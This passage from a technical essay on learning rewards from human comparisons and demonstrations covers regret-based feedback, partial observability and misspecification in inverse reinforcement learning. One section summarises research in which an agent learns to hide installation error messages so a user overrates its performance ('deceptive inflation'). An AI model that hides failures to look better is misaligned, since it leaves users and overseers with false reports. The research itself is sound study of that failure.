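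Now suppose the third drug provides 1.9 units of each and the clinic must use the same drug every day. This drug has the best worst-case score, 1.9, but maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights never selects it. With weights w₁ and w₂, one of the original drugs always earns at least 2(w₁ + w₂), while the third earns 1.9(w₁ + w₂). The selected drug therefore has a worst-case score of 0. Someone could reward the third drug directly, but only after working out that it is the best choice.

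*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if a rule for comparing policies on K objectives always favours an improvement in one objective when the others stay the same, the best policy under that rule is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. A weighted sum of the objectives can make such a mixture optimal only if all the policies in it have the same weighted sum.

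Skalse and Abate leave open whether one can bound the worst-case regret from replacing several objectives with a single reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) later shows that the optimal policies for weighted sums of learned objectives fall short of Pareto optimality by at most a fraction of the largest range of any objective. This does not settle the question, because a Pareto-optimal policy can still be bad. For example, always using the strong drug is Pareto optimal, but its worst-case score is 0.

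An agent that ignores risk can also lose almost all the utility available to it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,500 has the same average, 5.5, as the even chance of 11 or 0, so an agent that maximises the average still prefers it to a certain 5. But under square-root utility, the gamble's expected utility is only about 0.07, compared with 2.24 for the certain 5. The loss grows as the prize becomes larger and less likely, so any useful bound on it has to assume something about the gambles the environment offers.

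For modal goals, the loss may not appear until the environment changes. A reward fitted in the building where the door opens from both sides can rank the two routes correctly there. In the building where the door locks, the same reward still favours the short route, which is now worth −0.1, while the long route is worth 0.7.

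## When feedback does not report summed reward

If no sum of step rewards fits people's comparisons, a Markov reward may be unable to express their goal. It is also possible that a Markov reward does express the goal, but their comparisons don't reflect the sum of that reward.

### Two comparisons with two explanations

Suppose a judge compares some of the patient's days and gives two answers:

- an evening dose alone is better than no dose;
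- a morning dose alone is better than both doses.

The earlier sums showed that no Markov reward defined on the time of day and the action fits both answers, unless one answer is a random error.

One explanation is that two doses are harmful, so the goal depends on history. Another is that each dose is worth 1, whatever came before, but the judge sees only the pillbox. If one tablet is missing, she assumes that the patient took it. If two are missing, she suspects that the patient threw both away, and gives only a 20% chance that the patient took them. Two missing tablets are worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her, less than the 1 she assigns to one missing tablet, so she gives the same two answers as she would if two doses were harmful.

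If two doses are harmful, the agent must remember the morning dose to know to withhold the second. If the judge is only suspicious, the best policy gives both doses, and an agent with that memory would wrongly learn to withhold one. Repeating the two questions won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers. It helps more to keep the day the same and change what the judge knows, for example by showing her a video of the patient swallowing the tablets. If she now prefers two doses, her earlier feedback was wrong. If she doesn't, the pillbox wasn't the reason for her preference, though her feedback could still be wrong in some other way.

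Some errors in feedback produce no contradiction at all, including the one that researchers have studied most.

### Summed reward or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual assumption the partial return model. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in a shorter form, with r(A) again the summed reward of clip A:

P(A ≻ B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

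In their alternative, judges compare regret, which here measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. Let V*(s) be the expected return of an optimal policy from state s, and Q*(s, a) the same but with a as the first action. Then

regret(A) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

P(A ≻ B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A)).

An optimal action adds nothing to the regret, and any other action adds a positive amount. If actions have certain outcomes, the formula simplifies to

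regret(A) = V*(start) − [r(A) + V*(end)],

so the states in which the clip starts and ends matter as well as the rewards in between.

Suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a target. One clip shows two steps towards the target and another shows two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the partial return model predicts that judges will split evenly. But each step away loses the agent 1 and also adds a step to the way back, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has none. The regret model predicts that about 98% of answers will favour the first clip.

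The models also differ in how they account for luck. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high sum of rewards, but also positive regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard, depending on how they are trained or asked.

The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The patient's whole days meet these conditions, so regret can't explain the two answers about doses. More generally, regret is a sum of one number per step, so it can't explain answers that don't fit any such sum.

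What a learner can recover depends on the standard people use to compare behavior. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. An error-free judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is the right choice only if the prize is above 10. In the task with the target, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step leaves every comparison between equally long clips unchanged, but makes avoiding the target forever the best policy.

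To find out which model describes people better, the researchers taught subjects a Markov reward before asking for comparisons. Because they knew the goal, they could test the models of feedback separately from it. Subjects steered a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the run. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small gains for coins and small losses for roadblocks. Subjects saw these rewards as dollar amounts, practised driving and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

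| Model of the answers | Cross-entropy loss | Approximate typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicts the answers better than partial return does, but neither model predicts them well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the clip that improved more from its start state to its end state, which is more direct evidence against partial return.

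When the researchers trained policies on subsets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model. Without those comparisons, its policies did worse than choosing actions at random.

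### Reading regret as reward

If people answer by regret, it may seem surprising that methods based on summed reward work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. The learner looks for one number per step whose sums account for the answers. When the answers come from regret, it finds the optimal advantage,

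A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is the regret of a single step with its sign reversed. The fit can be perfect, so more comparisons in the same environment won't reveal the mistake.

If the learner finds the advantage exactly, mistaking it for a reward does little harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others are negative. The agent's total reward can therefore be at most 0, which it gets by always acting optimally, whatever the discount factor. If the agent also uses the true discount factor, all policies are ranked as they would be under the true reward, because a policy's expected total of advantages equals its expected return minus that of the best policy. Learning can even be faster, since the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In grid experiments, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

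A learned advantage is only approximate, however, and comparisons between equally long clips don't determine its overall level, because adding the same constant to every step changes both sums equally. If the learned advantages around some loop add up to a positive number, the agent can repeat the loop forever instead of finishing the task. If the total is negative for every loop, the agent will end the task even when it should carry on.

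Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, comparing an agent that treated the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, where every reward is 0, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

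The advantage also depends on the environment. If a shortcut opens, a reward of −1 per step will lead the agent to use it, but advantages learned beforehand will still penalise leaving the old route. Changing the environment can therefore expose the mistake when further comparisons cannot.

This interpretation also makes sense of an odd practice in training chat models. The usual methods compare single responses and treat each one as a complete task, even in a long conversation. If the learned number is a reward, this sets the discount factor to 0 without explanation. If it is an advantage, the best response is the same whatever the discount factor.

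### Feedback that depends on the agent's habits

The regret model compares the agent with an optimal policy, which stays the same while the agent learns. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that the standard people judge an agent by can shift as the agent's behaviour changes.

They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had programmed the dog's route in advance. In the first two episodes it crossed the green cells, took a detour around them or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog took the detour. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that episode.

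| Route in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step tended to earn praise from people who had seen worse behaviour and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers report an action's advantage over the agent's current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

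Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action gets a rating of +5 while the dog always chooses the worst action, but −5 once the dog always chooses the best one. The formula also predicts that praise for the best action fades as the dog adopts it. This matches earlier observations that trainers give less feedback over time, although that could also be because they get tired.

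The formula only partly fits the dog experiment. A dog that repeats its usual detour does neither better nor worse than its current policy, so its rating should be about 0. But these dogs got the lowest mean rating, although it was not significantly different from the mean for dogs that had previously taken the best route.

The assumption that fails here is that the same behaviour always gets the same feedback on average. More data can reveal the problem if it records what the agent did before each rating. Without that record, a learner that gets equal numbers of +5 and −5 ratings for the middle action estimates that the action is neutral, and further ratings only reduce the uncertainty of that estimate. Even a complete record can't rule out another explanation, that the trainer may value improvement for its own sake, which would be a goal that depends on history. The instructions in the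 dog experiment make that explanation less likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues avoid learning a reward. Their algorithm, COACH, uses each rating directly to make the rated action more or less likely, and they taught a physical robot five behaviours with it.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The judge with the pillbox is an example of a more general problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who sees observations instead of the full trajectory. From these, she forms a belief B, which gives the probability of each trajectory that could have produced them, and she compares clips by their expected returns under this belief. If a trajectory τ always produces the same observations O(τ), then unlimited comparisons lead the standard method to learn

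G_obs(τ) = Σ over τ′ of B(τ′ | O(τ)) × G(τ′),

up to a constant. It therefore learns how good a trajectory looks to the judge.

In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6. A user who sees no error might think it 90% likely that the agent changed nothing. The user would then value the hidden failure at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, which is much better than the visible failure's −5, although the hidden failure is actually worse.

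Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy increases the judge's overestimate of its performance. They call it overjustification when a policy sacrifices true reward to make a better impression, for example by filling the output with unnecessary logs. They prove that if observations are deterministic and optimising G_obs produces a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy shows at least one of these faults.

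More comparisons don't help, because the user's answers are consistent with what she sees. Showing her the hidden messages would reveal the error, and in theory, telling her exactly how the agent behaves would too. If she knew that it always hides failed installations, she would give a missing error message a score of −6. But training changes the agent's behaviour, so a belief that was reasonable at the start can become wrong as the agent learns to hide errors.

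A learner could try to correct for the judge's limited view, but Lang and colleagues show that several return functions may still fit her answers, even if the learner knows her belief exactly. This ambiguity disappears in some environments, but in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

The learner itself may also be unable to observe the full state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to estimate the hidden state from past observations. As with the dispenser that couldn't observe the morning dose, a goal that is Markov in the hidden state can appear to depend on history. The paper's bound on the error in the learned reward separates the effect of having too few comparisons from that of an inaccurate model of the environment, and collecting more comparisons reduces only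 the first.

### Impatience, memory and inexperience

A judge may also discount future rewards in a way that no fixed discount factor can match. Suppose she divides the value of relief by 1 + t when it is t days away. She prefers 2 units of relief today to 3 tomorrow, which are worth 1.5 to her now. If both options are ten days further away, they are worth 2/11 ≈ 0.18 and 3/12 = 0.25, so she prefers to wait. A learner given only the first choice can fit it with a discount factor below ⅔. Such a factor gives relief ten days away less than 2% of its full value, while the judge gives it 9%. Comparisons at several delays would reveal the mismatch, but comparisons of clips that last a second or two cannot.

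Memory can distort a judgement even without discounting. Under the peak-end rule, people judge an experience by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Two hours of pain at level 8 get a score of 8. Adding a third hour at level 4 lowers the score to (8 + 4)/2 = 6, so people who follow the rule prefer the longer experience, although it raises total pain from 16 to 20. A sum of rewards can fit this preference only if it gives the hour of pain at level 4 a positive reward.

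If the judge were shown the milder hour by itself, her comparisons would contradict this and show that a sum doesn't fit, but not whether her memory misrepresents her goal or she really cares about how things end. Hourly ratings would show how the experience felt at the time. If they disagree with her later judgement, someone still has to decide which represents the goal.

People may also still be finding out what they want, like a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person's choices in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best by copying recent choices. But no method can guarantee that it will learn how much better that action is than the others,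 however long it watches. If the person instead follows the Boltzmann formula, and their estimates approach the true values quickly enough, the observer can work out those values from how often the person chooses each action, once the values' total is fixed.

### Can a better feedback model absorb these errors?

A defender of Markov rewards can reply that these problems come from how the judge gives feedback rather than from the goal. The reward can stay Markov if the feedback model accounts for regret, the agent's habits, or the judge's beliefs or memory. The delivery study supports this reply, because replacing partial return with regret improved the predictions, and often the learned policies, while the reward remained Markov.

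With a flexible feedback model, a learner can also mistake a real feature of the goal for an effect of how the judge gives feedback. A reward of 1 per dose fits both answers about the patient if the model also assumes that the judge suspects that tablets were discarded. If two doses are harmful, an agent trained on this reward will still give both. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner can't infer both a person's values and how that person makes choices without further assumptions. The feedback model therefore needs separate evidence to support it.

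Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) provide some of this evidence in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to make people's answers fit a chosen preference model, again after teaching them the reward. One experiment showed participants each clip's partial return or regret and had about 40 people per group. The other experiments had 9 or 10. The last column of the table is based on a visual comparison of performance curves.

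| Change | Target model | Answers moved significantly towards the target? | Learned reward improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display the score | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the score | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train people to use the score | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
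| Train people, then switch to a new task | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | No | Yes |

Rewording a question can change people's feedback even if their goal stays the same. People who had learned the same rewards and saw the same pairs of paths gave different answers when the question changed from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The effect was small, but it means a reward-learning algorithm can't treat an answer as a direct report of the goal.

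Even a correct feedback model may not be enough to learn a reward that leads to good policies. After training, people followed partial return closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse policies than the rewards learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that partial return leaves out, such as the overall level of the reward.

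It can also be hard to predict which model a question will elicit. In another experiment, the grid contained tunnels that moved the van to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count lucky and unlucky outcomes, but the only significant shift was towards the regret model, which ignores luck.

These measurements support the reply for short clips on a grid, where the goal is known and the choice is between a few specific formulas. They don't cover risk aversion, uncertainty or other kinds of irrationality, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set aside. The 2026 results on hidden states and inexperienced people are mainly mathematical guarantees that rely on assumptions about the environment or the person.

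All the human experiments described here also gave people a Markov goal, so they couldn't test whether a flexible feedback model would hide a goal that depends on history. An experiment could teach some people that two doses are harmful and others that every dose is worth 1. Half of each group would see the patient and half would see only the pillbox. A working feedback model should recover the right goal in all four cases.

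## What a Markov learner infers from a goal that is not Markov

If a method's goal model contains no reward that matches what the person wants, the data determine which wrong reward the method learns.

### Noise, ambiguity and misspecification

If a judge sometimes answers at random, a small sample of her answers can mislead the learner. This noise averages out with more data.

Partial identifiability means that several rewards fit the data equally well, however much data there is. For example, comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine the overall level of a reward. The true reward is one of the rewards that fit, so this ambiguity is harmless if they all rank policies the same way.

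Misspecification means that the true goal, or the true link from goal to feedback, lies outside what the method can represent. More data then makes the learner more certain of a wrong answer. The cross-entropy loss shows why. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability p and the model predicts q. With unlimited data, the average loss on this pair is

H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term is the entropy of the judges' answers, which measures their noise. No model can reduce it. The second term measures how far the prediction is from the true rate, and it is zero only if q equals p. A misspecified learner can't make the second term zero for every pair. It instead minimizes the term's average over the pairs in the data, so the choice of pairs affects the result.

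### Fitting the two-dose patient

Suppose the judges know the patient's true values, which are 0 for no dose, 1 for a single dose and −10 for two. They answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumes, so the learner is wrong only about the goal. If the data are symmetric between morning and evening, the best fit gives both doses the same score x. A day with no dose then scores 0, a day with one dose scores x, and a day with both scores 2x.

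If judges only compare no dose with one dose, they prefer the dose in logistic(1) ≈ 73% of cases. The learner matches this rate exactly with x = 1. It then scores two doses at 2, the highest of the four days. An agent trained on this reward gives both doses, which has a true value of −10.

Now suppose judges compare all six pairs of days equally often. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to x is zero, which gives

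2 logistic(x) + logistic(2x) = logistic(1) + logistic(−10) + logistic(−11) ≈ 0.731.

The solution is x ≈ −0.88, which makes the left side about 2 × 0.293 + 0.146, or 0.731 after rounding. The comparison between the two single doses doesn't affect the solution, because the model predicts an even split for any x.

| Comparison | Judges who prefer the day with more doses | Prediction of the fitted model |
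|---|---|---|
| One dose against none | 73% | 29% |
| Two doses against none | 0.005% | 15% |
| Two doses against one | 0.002% | 29% |

The model can't assign the harm to the combination of doses, so it spreads the harm over each dose. An agent trained on this reward never gives a dose, and so achieves a true value of 0 when it could have achieved 1.

In cases between these two, judges compare each of the three pairs that involve two doses w times as often as each pair of none and one. The sign of x, the score per dose, depends on which way the comparisons push it from x = 0, where the model predicts 50% for every pair. The comparisons of none with one push x up in proportion to 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231. Those that involve two doses push it down in proportion to w × (0.5 + 0.5) = w, since judges almost never choose two doses. The score per dose is therefore positive if w is below about 0.23.

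| w | Score per dose | Score of two doses | What the agent does | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Gives both doses | −10 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | Gives both doses | −10 |
| 0.23 | About 0 | About 0 | All four days nearly tie | – |
| 1 | −0.88 | −1.77 | Gives no dose | 0 |

w = 0.23 means that about a quarter of the comparisons involve two doses, not counting comparisons between the two single doses. If the share is smaller, the agent gives both doses, even though the judges almost always reject a day with two doses. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't change this. Asking judges about the agent's current behaviour would help somewhat, because days with two doses would soon become common in the data, but it can only move the agent from giving two doses to giving none.

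The +1/−1 recipe gives a Markov reward that makes "morning only" the best day. None of the fits in the table produces such a reward, because they score both doses alike. An uneven set of comparisons can produce one. If judges compare only "no dose" with "morning only" and "morning only" with "both doses", the learner fits every answer perfectly with 1 for a morning dose and −11 for an evening dose. Three of the four days then have their true values, and the agent gives only the morning dose, which is a best policy.

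This reward is still wrong for the day nobody asked about, when the patient takes only the evening dose. It gives that day −11 instead of its true value of 1, so the agent will withhold the evening dose if the patient misses her morning one.

### The same goal learned from demonstrations

A learner could watch the patient instead of asking judges. Suppose the patient remembers whether she took the morning dose and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. In the morning, taking and skipping the dose can both lead to a day worth 1, so she takes it half the time. In the evening, she takes a dose 73% of the time if she skipped the morning one, and almost never if she took it. Overall, she takes an evening dose on about 37% of days.

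A Markov learner that also assumes Boltzmann choices with β = 1 fits only these two rates. It gives a morning dose a reward of 0, because the patient takes and skips it equally often. It gives an evening dose a reward of ln(0.366/0.634) ≈ −0.55, because she skips it more often than she takes it. An agent that maximizes these rewards never gives an evening dose and is indifferent about the morning one. If it tosses a coin in the morning, its days are worth 0.5 on average. The patient's days are worth about 0.87, so the agent does worse than she does, even though the learner was given her exact dose rates.

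The learner can infer even less from a patient who makes no mistakes. If she takes exactly one dose a day and tosses a coin to choose which, she takes each dose half the time. The learner then gives both doses a reward of 0, so taking two doses earns the same reward as taking one. But if she always takes the morning dose and never the evening one, a Markov reward can explain her behaviour, and the agent copies an optimal policy.

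### When a wrong model of the demonstrator is harmless

The mathematical theory of these errors mostly concerns the link from goal to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator has a true Markov reward R* and turns it into a policy by some rule g. The learner assumes a different rule f and finds a reward R_H that would explain the policy:

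f(R_H) = g(R*).

The learner's model f is robust to this mistake if every R_H that satisfies the equation is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f identify an equivalent reward when f is correct, and that g never produce behaviour that f rules out.

Two rewards can be equivalent in a weak sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a strict sense, if they order all policies the same way. No Markov reward orders policies the way the two-dose goal does, so none is equivalent to it in the strict sense.

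To apply these standards, one has to know which changes to a reward leave the policy ordering intact. Skalse and Abate prove that there are only three kinds, which one can combine in any way:

- Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, for some function Φ of states. This moves reward earlier or later in time without changing which policies are better.
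- Redistribution over next states, which raises the reward for one possible result of an action and lowers it for another, so that the average stays the same.

If a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, as the standard models assume, their behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Neither changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the data came from, so the ambiguity is harmless there. Optimal behaviour reveals less, because many rewards share the same best policies but rank the others differently.

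The table shows which mistakes each model tolerates.

| What the learner assumes | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ordering right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The demonstrator follows any other rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | The demonstrator behaves as this model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong weight on randomness |
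| Optimality | None | None |

A lemma used in the proofs explains the pattern. A learner tolerates a mistake if the real demonstrator always behaves as the assumed one would under some equivalent reward. Doubling β, for instance, has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which leaves the ordering unchanged.

A summary post with the same title, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an "epsilon-greedy" demonstrator, who usually takes the best action but occasionally picks one at random. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies. But suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and −100, and the demonstrator picks at random 10% of the time. She takes the best action 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. With β = 1, the learner infers that both of the other actions are ln(28) ≈ 3.3 worse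 than the best. It therefore can't distinguish a trivial mistake from a disastrous one, which matters if training stops short of the optimum.

### Why small errors can give very different rewards

A wrong discount factor or transition function is more serious. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard models tolerates any error in either, even under the weaker standard. This seems too strict, because an almost correct reward would fail the same test as a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate therefore measure the size of the error in a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

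Their measure, a STARC distance, removes the parts of each reward that potential shaping and redistribution can change. It then scales what is left to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two rewards order all policies identically and 1 if their orderings are opposite. By this formula, two rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, although the paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. A small distance limits the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other.

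A learner whose discount factor or transition function is wrong by any amount can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only condition on the environment is for the discount result, which requires that actions affect what happens next.

In the example behind the result for discounting, a direct route and a detour with one stop lead to the same place. Suppose the direct route earns 0. One candidate reward gives the detour 1 on its first step and 0 on its second. Another gives it 191 and then −200. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 1 under both, since 191 − 0.95 × 200 = 1, so a learner that assumes 0.95 can't tell them apart. With a discount factor of 0.96, the detour is still worth 1 under the first reward but 191 − 0.96 × 200 = −1 under the second, so it is better than the direct route under the first and worse under the second. If the true discount factor were 0.951, rewards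 about ten times as large would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate's example for transitions is a grid with slippery ground, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these three moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On slippery ground, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both. If the leftward moves have the opposite rewards and straight vertical moves earn 0, no demonstration on slippery ground can distinguish the two rewards. On dry ground, where the agent moves exactly as it intends, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

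A small error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred ordering. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen whenever a small change in the reward always causes only a small change in behaviour. For example, someone who takes a dose 50.1% of the time appears to like it slightly, but at 49.9% she appears to dislike it slightly. Excluding rewards close to zero doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of parts that don't affect the ordering. Getting the sign wrong does little harm if the person is nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot if she cares strongly and chooses erratically.

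These are worst-case results, and the worst cases can be strange. The reward of 191 followed by −200 fits the data, but a learner biased toward small or simple rewards wouldn't choose it. Skalse and Abate accept that one bad pair of rewards is enough to break their guarantee, and that a probabilistic analysis may be more relevant if something is known about likely rewards. Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the problem. For example, if only a single step ever earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

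In these results, both rewards are also compared under the same discount factor. A Boltzmann learner with a slightly wrong discount factor still fits the demonstrator's choices, so if an agent is trained on the learned reward in the same environment with the same wrong factor, its best actions are the ones the demonstrator takes most often. The danger is in using the reward with a different discount factor, moving it to a new environment, or reading it as a description of what the person values.

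A 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, cited in Skalse and Abate's longer review, tested many psychological models of human behaviour. It found that misspecified models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the error can shrink as the model improves.

### People who discount inconsistently

Exponential discounting is the only kind under which a person's preferences between two future options never change just because time passes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym membership to show how preferences can change under another kind. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. A person who discounts as the impatient judge did, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t, values the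 whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has the membership, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, because she sticks to her original plan. A naive one buys the membership and then goes home, because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A sophisticated one foresees it and never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would behave optimally in the ordinary sense.

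A learner that assumes optimal behaviour with exponential discounting will draw the wrong conclusion from the naive person, who pays for a membership and gets nothing from it. If going home is worth 0, the learner must infer that buying a membership is not a cost.

Knowing how the person discounts doesn't fully solve the problem. For noisy versions of all three types, Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data leave the reward too ambiguous to determine the best policy under ordinary exponential discounting. In tasks of limited length, this holds for nearly every environment unless the exponential factor matches how much the person discounts the next step. For the gym-goer that factor would be ½, and even then the data don't determine the best policy in some longer tasks. This is partial identifiability, not misspecification, because the learner's model is correct. It matters to anyone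 who wants an agent to serve a person's values without copying her impatience.

Steinhardt and Evans had warned about such errors in a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning with misspecified models. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she waits until the last day. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. A rational person would do the task at once or not at all, because waiting slightly reduces the reward and has no benefit.

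Two learners inferred Alice's preferences from her choices. The first modeled her as optimal apart from random noise. As she waited for six days, the additional data made it very confident in the false conclusion that finishing was worth less to her than the effort it took. When she finished on the last day, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the kind the gym-goer uses, and never became confident that Alice didn't care about finishing.

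### How to detect misspecification

A learned reward can be tested by how well it predicts held-out comparisons. For the two-dose patient, this test works only if those comparisons include days with two doses, because a learner trained and tested only on single doses predicts every rate perfectly.

Even if the relevant cases are present, average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose one comparison in a hundred involves two doses. The learner still scores two doses highest and gets nearly all those comparisons wrong, yet it predicts 72.4% of all answers correctly, compared with 73.4% for a perfect model. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that assigns high reward to boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating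 on getting those right.

Reporting errors by type of comparison therefore helps, and so does asking judges the same question many times, which shows how noisy their answers are. If judges reject two doses almost every time and the model predicts an even split, noise can't explain the difference. This check matters most for a learner that estimates the noise level from the data, because it can attribute its own misfit to carelessness by the judges, as the first learner did with Alice.

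Another test looks for cycles, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No score can produce a cycle, even a score that depends on the whole history, so a clear cycle rules out every reward model that gives each trajectory one number. The test needs several answers per pair, because if three days are equally good and judges choose at random, one answer per pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time. More importantly, a goal can be free of cycles without being Markov, as in the patient's case, where the four days have a consistent ranking.

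One can test the Markov assumption itself by checking whether the effect of a step depends on what else happened. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a Markov reward implies that adding a morning dose changes the log-odds of preferring a day by the same amount whether or not the patient also takes an evening dose. For these judges, the change is +1 without an evening dose and −11 with one. Twenty answers to each question would probably be enough to detect this difference, since about 15 judges would favour adding a morning dose to a day without doses, and almost certainly none would favour adding it to a day with an evening dose.

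This additivity test generalises the search for cycles. The two majority preferences "morning dose over none" and "evening dose over both" rule out a Markov reward because the preferred days together contain exactly the same steps as the rejected ones. Without discounting, a set of strict preferences over clips has no Markov reward exactly when, in some selection from the set, with repeats allowed, the preferred clips together contain the same steps as the rejected ones. A linear program can search for such a selection.

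The test needs examples in which both events occur. It also can't show whether the goal or the feedback caused a failure, as in the example of the judge with the pillbox.

Demonstrations allow a similar check, because the standard behavioural models predict that a person's choice depends only on the current state. The noisy patient's evening choices violate this, since she takes a dose 73% of the time after skipping the morning one and almost never after taking it. Habit could produce a similar pattern, so the check doesn't prove that her goal depends on history. A patient who takes the morning dose every day passes the check, because she never shows what she would do in the evening after missing a morning dose.

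## Language models: rewards that read the whole transcript

The two-dose patient's goal wasn't Markov because the evening state left out the morning dose. A language model's reward model avoids this problem as long as its context holds the full conversation, because it gives one score to the whole response together with the conversation before it. But this only deals with the strictly Markov assumption. The score is still a single number that ranks all responses in one order, training still averages it over responses, and it still covers one conversation at a time.

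### Why the history is already in the state

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the new token added.

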